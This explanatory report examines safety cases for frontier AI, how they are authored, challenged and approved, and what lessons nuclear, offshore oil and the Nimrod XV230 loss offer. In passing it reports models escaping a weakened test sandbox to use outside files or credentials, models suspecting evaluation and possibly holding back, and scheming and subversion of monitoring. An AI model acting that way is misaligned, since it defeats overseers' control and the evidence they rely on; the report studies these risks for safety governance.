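# Safety cases in frontier AI companies: who writes them, who challenges them and who decides

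## What is a safety case, and which decisions can it inform?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated operational context. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965 (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other industries such as rail and aerospace later adopted it. In the last few years, researchers, governments and companies have begun adapting it to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, trained by a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models can already help with cyberattacks. Later ones may help someone build a biological weapon, or act in ways their developer cannot control. Before a company trains such a model further, gives it to its own staff or sells access to it, someone has to judge whether that step is safe enough. In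 a safety case, the company writes down the reasons for that judgement so that other people can challenge them.

Authors write the safety case and assemble its evidence. Challengers, inside or outside the company, look for faults in it. Decision-makers (executives, board members or officials) then approve, restrict or refuse the proposed step.

### Scope, objectives, arguments, evidence

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into four components and illustrate them with a sketch for an invented model. They do not claim the sketch would be good enough for a real system, but it shows how the components fit together.

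The scope is the range of conditions under which the argument holds. The sketch describes an invented model with one trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), pre-trained using 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anyone with a free online account can use it through an API, an interface that lets outside software send the model requests. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. Models tend to grow more capable after release, because users find better prompts and build scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps), and because the developer may train them further. The scope therefore includes a buffer for one year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, and for additional training using up to 10% of the pre-training computation. Once the model has used up the buffer, the developer must prepare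 a new safety case.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of 10^-7 or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer therefore has to show that

P(event with ≥ 1,000 deaths, in one year) < 10^-7,

or less than one chance in ten million. Nobody could establish this by watching the model run. After T years without such an event, the usual 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T, so the clean record would have to last thirty million years. Only an argument can get anyone to a number like that. The objective need not be a number, though. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use qualitative objectives, or proxies such as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Makers of self-driving cars often use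 a comparison instead: the car must be at least as safe as a human driver.

The arguments break the objective into subclaims that together imply it, and the evidence supports the lowest-level subclaims. The sketch uses an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it could not cause the harm even if it tried. It splits this argument into a set of capability red lines and the claim that the model crosses none of them. The inference requires four things to be true, and each item on the sketch's evidence list fits naturally under one of them.

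| What has to be true | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| The red lines cover every dangerous capability through which the model could cause a 1,000-death event | A risk identification report, with its method, its taxonomy of risks and outside verification |
| A model below every red line could not cause such an event | An expert consultation on where to draw the lines, with the experts' names |
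| The model is below every red line today | An evaluation report with the test script, and a report by external red-teamers, who try to draw out bad behaviour |
| It will stay below them until the buffer runs out | A forecast, from past trends, of capability gains after deployment |

All four must hold. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each, and whose doubts are independent, should be about 81% confident in the four together. That leaves a 19% chance that at least one fails. This is not the probability of a catastrophe, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is flawed. But it is far larger than the one-in-ten-million chance that the argument is supposed to establish, and a better evaluation report can't make up for a missing red line. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the inference between them a defeater. The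 starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so the authors must answer the defeaters.

### Frameworks, system cards and test results

Frontier developers publish a good deal of safety documentation already, and most of it is something other than a safety case.

A safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from all its frontier models. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies typically set out which evaluations the company will run and when, and under what conditions it will halt development or deployment. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. High covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI requires sufficient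 safeguards before it deploys a model at High, and during development as well for a model at Critical.

A safety case concerns one system, and its authors can use it to show that the system meets the framework's terms. Buhl and colleagues argue that these authors must also defend the framework itself. A company can follow its policy exactly and still be unable to explain why a model just under a given threshold is safe to offer to the whole world.

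A system card is the developer's published description of a model and the tests it ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers areas such as biological and chemical risk, cyber capabilities and agentic safety, with results and a verdict for each. Cards like this arguably contain inability arguments already, but the arguments are implicit, so a reader has to reconstruct them before disputing them. A longer document can still be hard to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in Google's model card for that model and 217 in its safety and security report, and says he had no way to interpret some of the results in the longer document.

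A test result alone doesn't establish that a model is safe enough. Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement, but whether it is safe enough depends on what the model could reach after an escape, how the weakened sandbox compares with the real one, and whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test. Anyone writing a safety case would have to answer those questions in it.

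The published document that comes closest to a safety case may be a risk report, a developer's assessment of the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses the danger of misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) through eight numbered claims. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, plays the same role as the first row in the table above. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Its four subclaims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the training processes actually used and an alignment assessment. Unlike in the 2024 sketch, these are separate lines of support for one conclusion, so losing one weakens the claim without defeating it. However, none of the four supports a rating stronger than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat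 unlikely". Together they justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent of one another, so a challenger would do well to test that first.

### From author to decision-maker

In the basic process, the developer produces the safety case, an internal or external actor reviews it, and the decision-makers receive it. Sometimes one body, such as a regulator, both reviews and decides. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a diagram of the process in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues. In the diagram, a writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either rejects it and returns it with feedback or approves it and passes it to the decision-maker. The decision-maker can then approve it or reject it, also with feedback to the writer.

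Both return loops in the diagram lead back to the author. A dissatisfied decision-maker returns the case for the author to revise, and if the whole process restarts, the new version must pass the red team again. The diagram also gives the red team real power, because a case it rejects goes no further. The drawback is that the decision-maker sees only cases that have already been approved. Unless the company arranges otherwise, only the author and the red team know what objections came up and how many attempts the case took.

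Approval also means little if the person approving cannot follow the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says a decision-maker must sufficiently understand the decision and how it has been framed, the system in its context, and the justification for calling the system safe enough. It also calls for more than a signature, since a third person should be able to assess the decision-maker's understanding.

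### The decisions

Most writing on safety cases uses public release as its example. Developers also make risky decisions before and after release, and each can have a decision gate, a point that a model may not pass until a named body approves it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and lists safety cases among the company's new processes.

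The earliest decision a safety case can inform is whether to start or continue a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. A safety case for training is unusual because the model it covers does not exist yet or changes every day, so the argument has to rest on earlier models, smaller runs and, above all, containment. OpenAI accordingly relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training and more on alignment later. In its September 2026 guidelines, which covered only reinforcement learning and not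 deployment, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, comes next. It can carry risks even before a model is released. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on what it had learned, and then restored limited access. UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, before internal use and before commercial release.

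External deployment makes the model available to people or organisations outside the developer, and it usually involves more than one decision. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model released on different terms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. The safety argument for Fable therefore relies on the safeguards, and the argument for Mythos relies on the vetting of users. Any later decision to admit more organisations or relax a filter changes the scope of deployment again. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor in early testing, and an updated safety case would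 have to support its claim that the safeguards are as robust as before.

The last kind of decision is how to respond when somebody finds a weakness. Buhl and colleagues at the institute imagine a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, appearing on social media. The response team checks whether the safety case from the time of release already covers it. If so, the existing safeguards may suffice. If the argument assumed that no such jailbreak existed, the team knows which claim has failed. This only works if the developer keeps the safety case up to date after release.

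A safety case should state clearly which of these decisions it serves, but not every safety case does. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models could not scheme (covertly pursue their own aims), and cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) compares the case, the model card and the company's framework, and reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the case had played any part in the deployment decision or was research.

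### Kinds of argument, and where the models stand

Showing that a model is unable to cause harm is one of several ways to argue that it is safe. A developer can concede that the model has a dangerous ability and argue that safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and restricted access, keep it from causing harm. Researchers call this a control argument when the safeguards must work even if the model tries to get around them. The developer can also argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it would not cause harm even though it could. Buhl and colleagues list a fourth kind of argument, deference, which relies on other AI systems' judgment that the model is safe.

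Real safety cases combine different kinds of argument. In November 2026 OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test four claims about its models. Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first three bear on trustworthiness, while the fourth is about safeguards and matters most if one of the others is false.

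Inability arguments are the easiest to make, because developers already know, if imperfectly, how to test for dangerous abilities. They weaken as models improve, because the premise that the model lacks those abilities stops being true. The evidence also gets worse, because a capable model may recognise a test and hold back. Help Net Security reports, citing Anthropic, that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. An inability argument does not rely on the monitoring assistant in the 2024 sketch. Once the model crosses a red line, the safety case depends entirely on that assistant and similar safeguards, and the methods for showing that they are sufficient are less established.

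An inability argument holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause serious harm. By late 2026, companies could no longer make this argument in some fields but still could in others. In cybersecurity, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI had preliminary evidence in August that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at that level. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model at CB-1, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic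 can therefore still make an inability argument, but only for novel weapons.

The inability argument holds up best for the automation of AI research. When Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, though some components of the work are becoming automated. Elsewhere, as Mowshowitz reads Google's summary of its frontier safety assessment, the company cannot rule out that Argon has reached various thresholds. That uncertainty is enough to defeat an inability argument, because a safety case's authors carry the burden of proof.

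## How have safety cases worked in other industries?

Until 1974, most British workplace safety rules applied to a single industry or technology. Officials tended to write them after an accident, spelling out the precautions that companies had to take, and could not keep them up to date as technology changed. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals instead and left companies to work out how to meet them. The Act did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries widely adopted them to show that they were complying, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates the safety of British military aircraft. This made the people running a dangerous operation responsible for arguing that it was safe. How well this has worked depends a good deal on who checked their arguments.

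### Nuclear sites and oil platforms

On a British nuclear site, the company that holds the site licence (the licensee) writes the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches conditions to the licence. According to ONR's guidance, Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Conditions 14 and 15 require it to make arrangements for producing safety cases and reviewing them periodically. Under further conditions, ONR requires documents that justify the safety of building a plant, changing its design, commissioning it, experimenting on it and decommissioning it.

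The licensee also has to arrange internal challenge of its safety documents. Under Condition 14, ONR expects it to specify the qualified and experienced people who produce and maintain each document, and to categorise the documents by safety significance. The category should determine how much peer review and independent assessment a document gets, and whether it goes to the licensee's nuclear safety committee. ONR tells licensees to base the category on the potential hazard, not on their own assessment of the risk. Otherwise, authors who concluded that a terrible accident was very unlikely would face less scrutiny because of that conclusion.

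ONR describes the nuclear safety committee as an advisory body within the licensee's own governance. The committee takes an independent view of the state of nuclear safety across the whole organisation. ONR also warns its inspectors that a licensee can follow its arrangements for the committee and still have an ineffective one.

The regulator, ONR, can issue consents, approvals and directions, according to its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). A company with a site licence still needs separate permission to start building a reactor, as the trade magazine SHP reported when two companies were preparing to apply for licences. ONR typically takes up to two years to assess a licence application, and it continues to oversee the safety case and the company's ability to do the work through construction and commissioning.

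In the nuclear industry, peer reviewers, independent assessors and a committee inside the company can all scrutinise a highly significant safety document, while the UK AI Security Institute's diagram has a single red team. If the step the document covers also needs permission from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the regulator can still refuse it.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea production platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen chaired the public inquiry, and his recommendations led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations of 1992. The Military Aviation Authority quotes three of his principles: the people directly affected by a failure should organise safety, the safety case is how the operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and the safety case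 should be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

The words "to itself" make the operator the first reader of the safety case as well as its author, and they suggest that much of the benefit comes from doing the analysis. An operator that pays someone else to write the document may lose that benefit even if the document is correct.

Developers of autonomous vehicles write safety cases too. Buhl and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Favaro and colleagues from the robotaxi company Waymo. A vehicle company that approves its own software releases employs the people who write the safety case, those who challenge it and those who decide whether to release, and it does not need the kind of permission that ONR gives. A frontier AI developer that decides on its own releases is in the same position, so it can learn more from the nuclear licensee's internal checks than from the regulator's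 powers.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The best-documented failure of a safety case comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic suppression system. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

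Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had reached a very hot air pipe, most likely because a tank overflowed during refuelling. Three design changes had created the danger: the pipe itself (about 1969), an extra cooling system that used its hot air (about 1979) and permanent refuelling equipment (about 1989). If he was right about the overflow, the aircraft's design caused the accident without any component failing that day.

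The Nimrod had a safety case, which should have caught this. Regulations introduced in September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft. The Nimrod's took from 2001 to 2005 to complete and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations shared the work. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence unit that managed the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

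BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, were in both groups, so the share with unfinished work was between 40% and 70%. For many of the open hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much remained unresolved.

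QinetiQ was supposed to challenge BAE's work. It never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and asked no intelligent questions there. It then signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

The ministry's team was both the customer and the decision-maker. It gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the result, but it still signed off. The team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". By that stage the same people were writing part of the argument and accepting it, and the only outside check came from a company that had not read the material.

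So an organisation filled each role on paper. Each could also take reassurance from the others, which may be worse than leaving a role obviously vacant. The information that should have stopped the sign-off was already in the file. H73 was listed as an open hazard, which is a defeater that the safety case's own writers had recorded, so someone needed only to read the list and refuse to sign.

The safety case was also wrong about the aircraft, as the Military Aviation Authority sets out in its manual.

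| What the authors claimed | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the hot pipe | The area had neither |
| The pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the outside of the pipe cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in some places and was in poor condition in others |
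| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 |

The last row shows how little the claims had been checked. If the figure is a rate for the whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 30 million hours in 1988 to produce 30 leaks, which would have required more than 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop all year.

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these claims. But Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

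Haddon-Cave's explanation for why so many people let the Nimrod safety case through is that everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. But that record was much weaker evidence than they thought, because by the 3/T rule used earlier for AI models, thirty years without an accident of this kind only shows that the fleet's rate was below about one in ten per year. Money also mattered, as the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 people who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budgets, where once they had to be on top of airworthiness, as Haddon-Cave reported in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

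BAE Systems later apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

### What Haddon-Cave recommended, and what happened next

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but bring them in-house. Each type of aircraft would have a single concise document, backed by one risk register and maintained throughout the aircraft's life, and front-line operators and maintainers would have a major role in writing it. He also wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", so that authors would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety. He proposed a modest definition of the term, "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

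Haddon-Cave insisted that regulation be truly independent of operations, but he also recommended that the regulator own each Risk Case and help draw it up. A regulator that does this ends up judging its own work. The Military Aviation Authority's current manual makes the operator responsible instead, which is closer to Cullen's view.

The government accepted 80 of the recommendations, 62 in full and 18 in principle. It rejected four, including the new name, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The review had led to the Authority's creation in April 2010.

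The problem persisted after the reforms, even though the ministry had a new regulator, had a famous example of what not to do and had formally accepted nearly everything Haddon-Cave recommended. When the Authority audited safety cases, it found that people in military aviation poorly understood how to develop and use them. Too often, a safety case collected evidence without connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe. The Authority commissioned outside research, which reported in 2016, and rewrote its guidance.

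Most of the lessons were not new. Cullen had heard them at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. A senior railway inspector told him that hiring outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness, a former inspector, complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Senior executives, however, said their employees' contributions had been surprisingly valuable.

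### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. This is plausible, since the fatal hazard was already on the list, but it is a judgement made with hindsight about one aircraft. Nobody convenes an inquiry when an engineer writing a safety case notices a dangerous pipe and has it moved, so the public record leaves out such successes and makes the method look worse than it is. The record may also leave out bad safety cases for systems that happen not to fail, which could make the method look better than it is.

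Disasters are too rare for accident statistics to show whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has a disaster every 25 years on average, at random, and then adopts safety cases that make no difference. It still has a 37% chance (e^-1) of getting through the next 25 years without a disaster. That chance falls to 5% only over about 75 years. Offshore safety cases have existed since 1992, so for an industry with that accident rate, even a clean record since then would not settle whether they prevent disasters.

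Reforms also tend to happen at the same time. The British government responded to the Nimrod review with a new approach to safety cases, a new regulator, a new structure of responsible officers and a new system of accident inquiries, as Haddon-Cave noted in his statement welcoming the response, *Nimrod Review* (2009). If military aircraft have become safer since, it would be very hard to tell which of these changes was responsible.

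The research literature, as Buhl and colleagues summarise it, does not resolve these problems. They cite Habli and colleagues (2021) on how little empirical evidence there is that safety cases work, and Koopman (2022) on how difficult it is to produce any. They cite Rinehart and colleagues (2017), who found that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Practitioners are well placed to say whether writing a safety case exposed a hazard or changed a design. But they can't see from their own projects whether accident rates fell, and people who have built careers on a method are not neutral about it. Buhl and colleagues also cite the Health Foundation, a British charity, for the fact that safety cases are recognised best practice in the UK. That shows that the profession accepts the method, but not that the method prevents accidents. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, was completed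 when safety cases were already compulsory for military aircraft.

The evidence about how safety cases go wrong is better. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace regulator, has reviewed many of them. In the poor ones it found assertions in place of argument, unjustified assumptions and unidentified major hazards. It also found weak treatment of uncertain data, human factors and software, too little involvement by senior managers, and doubt about who owned the document. The list doesn't show how common these faults are. But the regulator found them by reading the documents, without waiting for an accident, and Haddon-Cave found several of the same faults.

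Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, has concluded from this kind of experience that industries should keep checking whether each safety case adds anything to safety, rather than being satisfied that the cases exist and that regulators accept them. This is a lower standard of proof than showing that accidents have fallen, but an organisation can apply it by asking what the authors learned and what anyone changed in response. For H73, the authors listed the hazard without changing anything as a result.

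### Does arguing for safety make people overconfident?

Buhl and colleagues cite critics, including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who argue that safety cases give false assurance because it is very difficult to write an adequate one or review it effectively. Leveson is most closely associated with the objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest.

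Haddon-Cave doesn't oppose safety cases, but he saw the same thing in the military ones he examined and called them self-fulfilling prophecies. Authors argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking how its hazards might make it unsafe. He was also wary of the Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that many authors use. These start with a claim at the top, usually that the system is safe, and break it down into subclaims, so the reader sees the conclusion before any evidence. Some that he saw were yards long. Kelly, who has written extensively about the notation, agrees that a complicated coloured diagram can dazzle both its authors and its reviewers.

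Kelly adds that the pressure on authors depends on when they start. If the design is already final, they may find a problem that only an expensive redesign would fix. They may then be tempted to write what he calls an apologetic safety case, in which they admit that part of the system doesn't quite work as intended but argue that something else makes it OK.

Practitioners concede a good deal of the objection, but they have several replies. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid would have safety cases argue that the risks are controlled, and identify where more work is needed, instead of arguing that the system is safe. Haddon-Cave shared their concerns, and his "Risk Case" rests on the same idea. The change probably helps a little, but the Nimrod is poor evidence for it. The ministry's team was already making a claim about risk when it used the word "tolerable", and it reached the wrong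 answer because it had not examined the hazard properly.

Kelly's more convincing reply is that a safety case needs some people who can build the argument and others who can challenge it, and that organisations often forget the second group. Only a strong safety case will survive a capable challenger. On this view, some authors' bias is tolerable, and perhaps inevitable, as long as somebody else is looking for the flaws.

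This answers the objection only where the challengers are good, and it makes the value of the exercise depend on the skill that, by Kelly's own account, is most often missing. The Nimrod safety case had a paid independent adviser, who did not improve it.

Still, the format isn't to blame for everything. People believed that the Nimrod was safe before anyone began the safety case, and a team filling in a checklist would have believed it too. The older system of detailed rules covered only the dangers that officials already knew about. Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod safety case as a "lamentable job from start to finish", but he still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. Confirmation bias is therefore a reason to spend more on challengers, and to distrust any safety case that capable challengers haven't tested. It is a weaker reason to give up explicit arguments,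 because an overconfident company is even harder to correct if it writes nothing down.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The division of labour carries over best to AI, because it concerns how people behave in organisations and has little to do with reactors or aircraft. An AI developer can adopt ONR's rule about hazards now. Under that rule, a safety case arguing that a model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon should get the company's most demanding review, even if its writers put the risk near zero. The lesson of RAF Kinloss applies too, since OpenAI's staff also noticed failures in internal use that the tests had missed. A decision-maker can insist on a count of unresolved defeaters before signing a safety case.

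Safety case arrangements designed for stable conditions do not carry over to frontier AI. In civil aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because the context of commercial flying is clearly defined, stable and well understood. Military flying varies much more, so the Authority wants a single safety case that covers the equipment, the people and the procedures together. A general-purpose model available to anyone with an account is even further from the airline's situation, because its users decide the operating context. It also changes faster. Anthropic produced Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 in the same year, while the three changes that led to the loss of XV230 came about ten years apart, and people still failed to see how they combined.

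Accident data is also missing, at least for the catastrophes that frontier safety cases are mainly about. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had decades of leak reports, and an outsider could later prove that they were wrong not to use them. There is no similar record of how often models of a certain capability have contributed to an event with a thousand deaths. Challengers have to work from tests, near misses and reasoning about events that haven't happened, which makes it harder to show that an author is wrong. A company that has released several models without a disaster will still be tempted to assume that the next one is "safe anyway" and treat its safety case as paperwork, even though its record will be much shorter than the Nimrod's thirty years.

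ONR has legal powers over the sites it oversees, and its assessors judge safety cases against established principles. Buhl and colleagues describe the methodology for frontier AI as early-stage, and they expect that both developers and regulators will have to build the capacity to review safety cases. They add that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities. An AI regulator would therefore have to decide whether to accept an argument while still learning what an adequate one looks like. It would also have to be quick, because the buffer in Buhl and colleagues' sketch covers only one year, whereas ONR can take up to two years over a licence application.

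## Who should write the safety case, and when?

Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that the aircraft had a safety case. Something similar can happen at a frontier AI company, even if everyone works in the same office. The engineers who train a model know what goes into it, but other people test it, and others build its filters and guard the servers. Somebody has to combine what they all know into a single argument, early enough to affect how the company builds the model.

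### Three ways to divide the writing

The company can assign the safety case to a dedicated team, to the model's developers, or to a small editorial team that draws on specialists in evaluation, security and safeguards.

| Authors | Who knows the system | Who has an interest in release | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | Mainly the developers, who have to explain it to the authors | The company, more than the authors themselves | The head of the team, who depends on what others disclose |
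| Development team | The authors | The authors, who want to see their work released | The head of development, who also answers for the schedule |
| Editorial team with specialists | Each specialist, for one part | Specialists, who want their own tests or safeguards to look good | Each specialist for a claim, and the lead editor for whether the claims add up |

Buhl and colleagues suggest a dedicated team, with a separate internal team to review its work. A dedicated team gets better with practice because its members remember which arguments reviewers found flaws in last time. They also have less at stake in any one release. But their knowledge of the model is largely second-hand. If an engineer changes the training setup a week before release, they find out only if somebody tells them.

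The developers don't have that problem, and they can fix what they find. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imagine an engineering team deciding whether to fine-tune a model to refuse requests about stealing money from a bank. If a safety case is already under way, the engineers can consult it before they decide. But developers have spent months on the model and want to release it. If they overlooked a hazard when they designed the model, they will probably overlook it again when they write the safety case.

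An editorial team assigns each claim to the person best placed to defend it and writes the argument that connects the claims. OpenAI has divided an outside assessment of its models in a similar way. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research took the four claims about subversion, while Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, is analysing the models' internals. These outsiders are checking claims, not writing them, but authors could divide the work the same way.

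Even if each claim is correct, the safety case can miss risks that fall between them. The evaluation lead may be right that the model can't complete a dangerous task without special tools, and the safeguards lead may be right that the filter catches direct requests for help with it. But neither claim covers a user who supplies the tools and splits the request into innocent-looking pieces. Nobody is responsible for such gaps unless the lead editor is.

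The editorial arrangement still seems the best fit for a frontier model, mainly because no single team is likely to know enough about biology, computer security and training to write the whole case. It works only if the lead editor can hold back an unfinished case.

David Robinson's time at OpenAI suggests how hard that could be. He led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with each major launch. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* counts 12 of them, and Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* names him as lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card. He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models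 when it needs to slow down, and it had just withdrawn one. This is one person's account, and a system card isn't a safety case. But Robinson's job was close to that of a lead author, and an author who can't delay a launch has little time to find out what is wrong with the model.

### Starting before the model exists

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (March 2026), Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, three researchers at York, argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases from industries such as aerospace but left out much of the practice. Engineers in those industries start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas AI researchers, they say, mostly write one to justify releasing a model that already exists. If the techniques don't carry over, they argue, other industries' use of safety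 cases gives AI companies no reason to use them.

They compare a model with an aircraft engine. An engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing what happens when a bird hits it is one step among many. A developer who first asks about safety just before release can only say that nobody has found a problem yet.

Starting late also removes the best options for dealing with a hazard. Safety engineers first try to eliminate it. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and then a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The York paper applies this to a model that could help someone make a weapon. The ability comes partly from the pre-training data, and there is too much data to remove everything relevant. So the developer trains the model to refuse, using human feedback, finds this imperfect, and adds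 training that teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner accepts the remaining risk, including the side effect that human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

A developer can take the later steps at almost any time, but it can filter the pre-training data and choose the architecture only before pre-training. The paper mentions designs that may perform better but reason in a form that people can't read. A company that adopts one can't later argue that its staff would notice a dangerous plan in the model's written reasoning.

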